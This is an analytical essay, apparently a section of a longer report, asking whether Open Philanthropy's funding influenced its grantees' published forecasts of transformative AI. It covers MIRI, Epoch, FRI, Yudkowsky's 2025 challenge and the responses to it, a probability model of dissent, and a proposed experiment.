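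The five grants add up to $14.76 million, which matches MIRI's total from Open Philanthropy as of July 2022. By then, Open Philanthropy had apparently given MIRI nothing new in more than two years. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 that went through MIRI in November 2020, but the money was for AI Impacts, a separate research project.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained why it stopped funding MIRI, but it had published its doubts from the beginning. When it renewed the funding in 2017, it recalled that it had been unconvinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than other AI safety research, and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. In 2019 and 2020, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

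These doubts can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy had increased MIRI's funding while holding them. By 2020 it was giving nearly nine times as much a year as in 2016. From 2019 it gave the decision to a committee, and in 2020 it set the amount by combining the members' separate judgements. A modest change in a few members' opinions could have ended the funding, leaving Open Philanthropy with no single reason to announce.

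MIRI had also changed its plans. It came to regard its mathematical research as a failure and turned to arguing for a halt to AI development. Open Philanthropy had doubted the research all along, so it had little reason to keep funding it once MIRI had given up on it, and the new work was different from anything Open Philanthropy had agreed to support.

Shorter timelines may have counted against MIRI too. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought MIRI's research would be least useful if transformative AI came soon, and by 2022 Cotra thought it would more likely than not arrive within 20 years. Yudkowsky had been arguing for even earlier dates, so agreeing with him on timing would have given the funder less reason to pay for MIRI's mathematics.

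The least charitable explanation is that Yudkowsky's 2021 essay mocking Cotra's report annoyed the people who decided on MIRI's grants. The essay appeared a few months before the last grant ran out, and no renewal followed. But the timing would be the same if the committee had already lost interest or MIRI had not asked for more money. Karnofsky replied publicly and at length, and gave no hint that MIRI's funding was at risk.

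Open Philanthropy gave Epoch more money after Epoch contradicted it, but gave MIRI none after MIRI did the same. The funder may care about usefulness and ignore disagreement, or it may welcome rival estimates but resent being told that its whole method is worthless. To tell which, we would need to know what the grantmakers said to one another about MIRI in 2021 and 2022, which Open Philanthropy has not published.

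## What the contradictions reveal about the funder's influence

Open Philanthropy's grant records show how it treated grantees who had already contradicted it, but not which conclusions grantees kept to themselves or which researchers never got a grant. The funder's forecasts could have influenced grantees in at least four ways, and a public contradiction is good evidence against only some of them.

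### Four kinds of influence

The simplest way for a funder to influence which forecasts get published is to choose researchers who agree with it. A funder that expects transformative AI in 30 years may fund researchers who already expect the same, and then nobody has to change their mind. Researchers who already have a grant may disagree with the funder but keep quiet, or publish a milder version of what they think, because they fear losing the money.

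Even without a financial motive, researchers may defer to the funder's date because they respect the people who produced it. A shared framework is harder to notice than this deference. Once a funder has published a detailed model, other researchers may spend their time correcting its inputs and never ask whether the model is a good way to answer the question.

Each kind of influence would leave a different pattern in published forecasts:

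| Influence | Grantees before their first grant | Grantees afterwards | Researchers without the funder's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already close to the funder's date | Little change | Further away, especially rejected applicants |
| Fear of losing money | No closer than anyone else | Closer in public but not in private | No effect |
| Deference | No closer until the funder publishes | Closer once the funder publishes | Also closer once the funder publishes |
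| Shared framework | Varied methods | The funder's method, with different numbers | The same method, if they have read the funder's work |

Epoch's record is the strongest evidence against the idea that grantees are afraid to contradict their funder. Its researchers published forecasts that differed from Cotra's and Davidson's while Open Philanthropy provided most of their funding, so any fear was too weak to silence them. They may still have been cautious, because the bluntest dissent appeared under individual names in a newsletter that carries a disclaimer, while Epoch's formal papers built on the funder's models. But Epoch's staff also disagreed with one another, which could explain the individual names, since Epoch could hardly have endorsed any one of their dates.

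In December 2025, about eight months after leaving Epoch, Matthew Barnett wrote that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it, and gave his own as about 2045. That is closer to her 2020 median than the 2036 that came out of the model he had worked on at Epoch. If fear of the funder had been pulling his forecasts towards Cotra's, they should have moved away from hers once he left. The comparison is limited, because it covers one person and the 2036 was never his considered view.

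It is also unclear whose opinion a grantee should worry about. Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, can disagree with the staff who recommend the grants. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, which was about the foundation's decision to leave a handful of causes, someone apparently writing for the donors told a critic that many people at Open Philanthropy shared the critic's view rather than his own. A grantee could therefore contradict Cotra on something that didn't matter to the donors.

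Contradictions are much weaker evidence against the funder selecting for agreement, since they come only from people it chose. Open Philanthropy chose MIRI partly for its pessimism, so it was not simply looking for agreement. But nobody outside the organisation knows which applicants it turned down or what dates they expected.

### Agreement about method

Epoch and FRI mostly disputed the funder's numbers. Epoch dropped Cotra's brain comparisons but still asked when someone could afford enough training compute, and FRI put its forecasters' figures into her model. Epoch's later research on automated AI development used the same kind of growth equation as Davidson.

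A shared framework would produce this, but researchers thinking independently could easily have reached the same method. Moravec compared computers with brains in 1988, decades before Open Philanthropy existed. Epoch's founders were measuring the growth of training compute before they had a grant, and the measurements were a good reason to take compute seriously, because AI systems kept improving as companies used more of it to train them.

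Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's method but not her forecast. He has argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation of her model, adding whatever they think it leaves out. When he replaced the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030, two decades before hers. Yudkowsky later asked him why, if the same model could yield 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that he had started from an intuition and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

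A framework can also hide disagreement. Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' inputs, gave transformative AI a far higher probability than they did. Most of their disagreement was with the model's assumptions, but someone who read only its result would think they broadly accepted the funder's picture and expected slower spending.

Drug research has a similar problem. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists the framing of questions as one way a sponsor can influence a study's outcome. A company that chooses which drug to compare with its own may not need to influence anything else. Likewise, if a funder's grantees all ask when compute will be sufficient, the funder has little reason to mind if they disagree about the year.

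Yudkowsky rejected Open Philanthropy's compute-based framework entirely, and Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue instead of using it. The strongest sign of the framework's influence would be researchers switching from other methods to compute models soon after Open Philanthropy published one, but nobody seems to have checked whether that happened.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had held mistaken views on AI, that these views controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones. His two examples were Cotra's 2020 median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. He asked people who knew the organisation from the inside to correct his account.

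His most direct evidence was his memory of what Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person. He recalled them saying that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, that such views would control MIRI's chances of a grant, and that MIRI should therefore address those premises if it wanted money. If he remembers this accurately, someone at the funder told a grantee that the forecasts mattered to the grantee's funding.

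Yudkowsky thought tolerating dissent proved very little. An organisation can publish dissenters, invite them to speak and ask them to its parties while allocating its money according to the majority view. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them.

He accepted only evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the EA Forum discussion of the post, he explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's views had always tracked the reactions of people whose respect it wanted, so its later tolerance of short timelines was not evidence of how it had behaved when they were embarrassing.

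That restriction excludes FRI's tournament results and nearly all of Epoch's dissent, because they came later. Of the main contradictions, only Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is early enough, and MIRI got no new grant after it.

Others disputed the history. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, had seen the reports as honest attempts to work out the answer and put the reasoning where others could attack it. He granted that it was somewhat confounding for the forecasters to work at a big funder, but thought this mattered much less than having the arguments in print. Yudkowsky agreed that they had been earnest, but thought they had not realised how hard it is to form beliefs that one's funders and friends don't influence. On that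 view, Cotra and Davidson were subject to the same pressures as their grantees.

### The defence of Open Philanthropy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest answer in the LessWrong discussion of the same post. He accepted much of the description but disagreed about its implications. He said that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin.

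Shah thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. If AI arrives in ten years, safety work done now may decide how things turn out, but if it arrives in 50, other people will have decades to do the work. A funder with a 30-year median will therefore still give much of its money to projects that would help if AI came sooner.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than the figures Yudkowsky cited. Karnofsky's 2016 essay supports him, because it says that a probability above 10% of transformative AI by 2036 was an important reason for giving AI such high priority. Shlegeris added that the grants would have been very different if staff had assumed that AI was more than 30 years off and the risk was below 10%.

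Karnofsky said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 above 50%, and he now gives the same chance for about 2031. But he didn't think a poor forecast had to mean poor decisions. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without a precise forecast of its price. He also recalled that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, which he thought would often have been worse.

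None of this met Yudkowsky's standard. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while someone else directs people to the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week. He was not impressed by the funder's preparations for the unlikely case if its public estimates made others feel safe. Shlegeris replied that, for the comparison to fit, the passenger would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

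The defence weakens Epoch's dissent as proof of independence. If a grantee's median date hardly affected its chances of a grant, Epoch risked very little by contradicting Cotra's median. Its researchers may have been free to disagree because the disagreement did not matter to their funder.

MIRI may have been an exception, because the funder's advisers thought its mathematical research would help least if AI came soon. But then a 30-year forecast should have improved MIRI's chances, and Yudkowsky implies the opposite. His account makes more sense if the estimate of ruin was what counted against MIRI.

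Another commenter had heard a different explanation, a rumour that academics whom Open Philanthropy consulted had dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks, and that the funder worried about its own credibility if it was seen with them. The commenter thought the small size of the 2016 grant fitted this story. If the rumour is true, MIRI's reputation would have limited its funding more than anyone's forecast.

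### Whether grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear

Shah anticipated the objection that researchers would bend their beliefs to please Open Philanthropy, and said its staff had cared a lot about preventing this. When he worked at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded, he asked a staff member from the funder for their view on a question. They declined to answer because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". He found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were opinionated enough to cope.

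This is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky remembers, but both accounts may be true, since they concern different grantees and probably different staff. In any case, silence in private conversations could have little effect once the reports were public, because from September 2020 any grantee could look up Cotra's dates.

Shah conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. He agreed that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that they did so more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. He saw the same deference towards Yudkowsky among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If people can't tell when they are deferring, then assurances from grantees, and from Shah himself, that they weren't influenced are weak evidence.

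Yudkowsky expected the problem to come from "a combination of selection effects and researchers knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", and said he had no estimate of how much each contributed. As an example, he said Open Philanthropy could hire superforecasters and get back a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. FRI reported 2.3% for its superforecasters.

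The superforecasters are a poor example of the funder's influence. As one commenter pointed out, they expected much slower AI progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. If they had wanted to please the funder, or if it had picked them because they agreed with it, their forecasts should have been closer to those of Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra. The simpler explanation is that most people, including superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would progress.

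Yudkowsky replied that a funder may want a particular kind of disagreement. He argued that an organisation that likes to look open-minded will welcome critics who say it worries too much, and that the superforecasters could have guessed this. As evidence, he claimed that all the money in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. That is close to the truth, as at least four of the six winners argued for a less alarming view. A commenter on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* said that the winning essays suggested Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI.

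The theory is too flexible, though. The commenter who had defended the superforecasters noted that one could tell the opposite story, in which a funder wants its critics to be more extreme than itself so that its own views look moderate. Because the theory treats both agreement and disagreement in one direction as signs of influence, it needs independent evidence of what the funder secretly wanted. Yudkowsky accepted some of this and said he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters' forecast was honest but terrible.

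The published forecasts may also have differed from what some people privately believed. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people Open Philanthropy treated as senior AI advisers. The hosts took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known, because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. If so, a grantee who contradicted Cotra's report might have agreed with the funder's own advisers.

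Open Philanthropy's defenders had better evidence on one charge. Yudkowsky's account suggests that the funder would have held back forecasts of rapid change until ChatGPT made them acceptable, and Davidson's takeoff report did come out two months after ChatGPT. But someone who helped engineer Davidson's model said that a working version existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT appeared. Shah added that a large, badly run organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, altered its strategy and finished such a report in two months.

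### How much one contradiction should count

A few public disagreements can't settle whether a funder constrains its grantees' forecasts. Suppose a funder has ten grantees and each publishes a median date for transformative AI. Their dates would vary around the funder's in either case, with a standard deviation of 16 years if the grantees are free and 8 years if the funder constrains them.

The 16 years has some basis in real forecasts. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute when they expected AGI, and they answered without seeing one another's forecasts. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a standard deviation of about 16 years. The 8 years is just half of that.

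Count a grantee as contradicting the funder if its date is more than ten years away. If the dates follow a normal distribution, the probability for one grantee is:

*P(more than 10 years away) = 2 × [1 − Φ(10/σ)]*

Here σ is the standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The chance that a grantee contradicts the funder is 53% if the grantee is free and 21% if it is constrained. With ten independent grantees, the chance that at least one contradicts the funder is 1 − 0.47¹⁰, or more than 99.9%, if they are free, and 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%, if they are constrained.

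| What an observer sees | Probability if free | Probability if constrained | Belief that grantees are free, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one contradiction | over 99.9% | 91% | 52% |
| Exactly two | 3% | 30% | 9% |
| Exactly five | 24% | 3% | 88% |

Finding one dissenter among the ten grantees is only weak evidence that they are free to disagree, because a constrained group would almost certainly contain one too. The number of dissenters is much more informative. Free grantees would produce 5.3 contradictions on average and constrained ones 2.1, so counting only two is strong reason to suspect constraint.

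Epoch, FRI and MIRI attract attention because they disagreed with their funder, so counting only them can't show how often grantees disagree. The count needs to include every grantee that published a forecast and, ideally, those that decided not to publish one.

The gap between Erdil and Barnett, the most cautious and probably the most aggressive forecasters at Epoch, is a rough check on the spread of forecasts within one grantee. In March 2025 they were 20 to 25 years apart on when economic growth would exceed 5%. Epoch had 13 staff in early 2023. If 13 people's dates had a standard deviation of 16 years, the earliest and latest would be about 53 years apart on average. With a standard deviation of 8 years, they would be about 27 years apart, which is much closer to the gap between Erdil and Barnett.

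So the disagreement is rather small for a group of that size, though it looked dramatic on a podcast. This doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy made the forecasts similar. Epoch had hired all of these people, and they talked to one another and had the same data. Forecasts everywhere may also have moved closer together after 2017, as AI improved and very late dates became harder to defend. To judge whether Epoch's range was narrow, we would have to compare it with forecasts made in the same year by people who had other sources of money.

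The calculation also assumes that the forecasts of grantees free of the funder's influence would centre on the funder's date. If they centred ten years earlier, the expected number of contradictions would rise to about six, nearly all of them earlier than the funder's date. The direction of disagreement therefore provides information that a simple count omits, as Yudkowsky's complaint about the contest implies.

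### A controlled test

Medical researchers have long asked whether the source of funding changes a study's findings, and they answer by comparing many studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-funded drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

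Standard checks of study quality could not explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Sound methods in one of Epoch's papers would therefore not rule out influence from its funder. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their own results less often, so it may be worth checking whether the summary of an AI forecast matches its numbers.

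A similar test of AI forecasts would start by collecting every forecast of timelines or takeoff speed published since 2020 by Open Philanthropy's grantees and by comparable researchers it didn't fund. Two people who didn't know who had funded each forecast would convert them all to common definitions. They would then record how far and in which direction each forecast differed from the funder's latest published figure at the time, and whether it relied on a compute model.

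The dates need careful comparison because influence can run both ways. Coefficient Giving's staff have used Epoch's numbers to update their own timelines, so the two organisations might come to agree because the funder changed its view. Forecasts generally also changed after ChatGPT, so the comparison group must come from the same period. If the average gap between grantees' dates and the funder's fell from 16 years before their first grant to 10 afterwards, while the gap for similar researchers fell from 16 to 13, only three years of the grantees' six-year fall could be due to the grant.

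To separate a grant's effect on forecasts from the funder's choice of whom to fund, researchers need forecasts from rejected applicants. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff would be most informative, since they are likely to be similar in other ways. Open Philanthropy's committee combined its members' separate judgements when it set the size of MIRI's 2020 grant, so it may have scores that identify applicants near the cutoff.

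Published grant records would not be enough to sort researchers into funded and unfunded groups. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter searched Open Philanthropy's grants and concluded that it probably hadn't paid for a set of AI forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had advised it. Steinhardt replied that it had, apparently by paying the forecasting company directly.

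The test may also need more independent forecasts of transformative AI than exist. If the true standard deviations were 16 and 8 years, the test would need about 20 independent forecasts in each group to detect the difference 90% of the time. If the funder's influence only reduced the standard deviation from 16 to 12, it would need roughly 100 in each group. Several researchers at one organisation who share data and discuss their views do not count as several independent forecasters.

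An experiment could test for fear and deference with fewer complications. An organisation with no ties to Coefficient Giving would ask grantees and other researchers for their median forecast dates. It would tell a randomly chosen half that the funder would see their names beside their answers, and promise the rest anonymity. If grantees gave dates closer to the funder's when they expected to be named, and other researchers did not, this would be direct evidence that money affects what grantees say.

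To test deference, the organisation could show some participants the funder's latest forecast before asking for theirs. Participants who respected the funder's researchers would move towards its forecast whether or not they had a grant. Most participants would already have seen the forecast, so the experiment would work best just before the funder published a new one. Coefficient Giving could let an outside group collect forecasts from grantees before it releases its updated timelines analysis.
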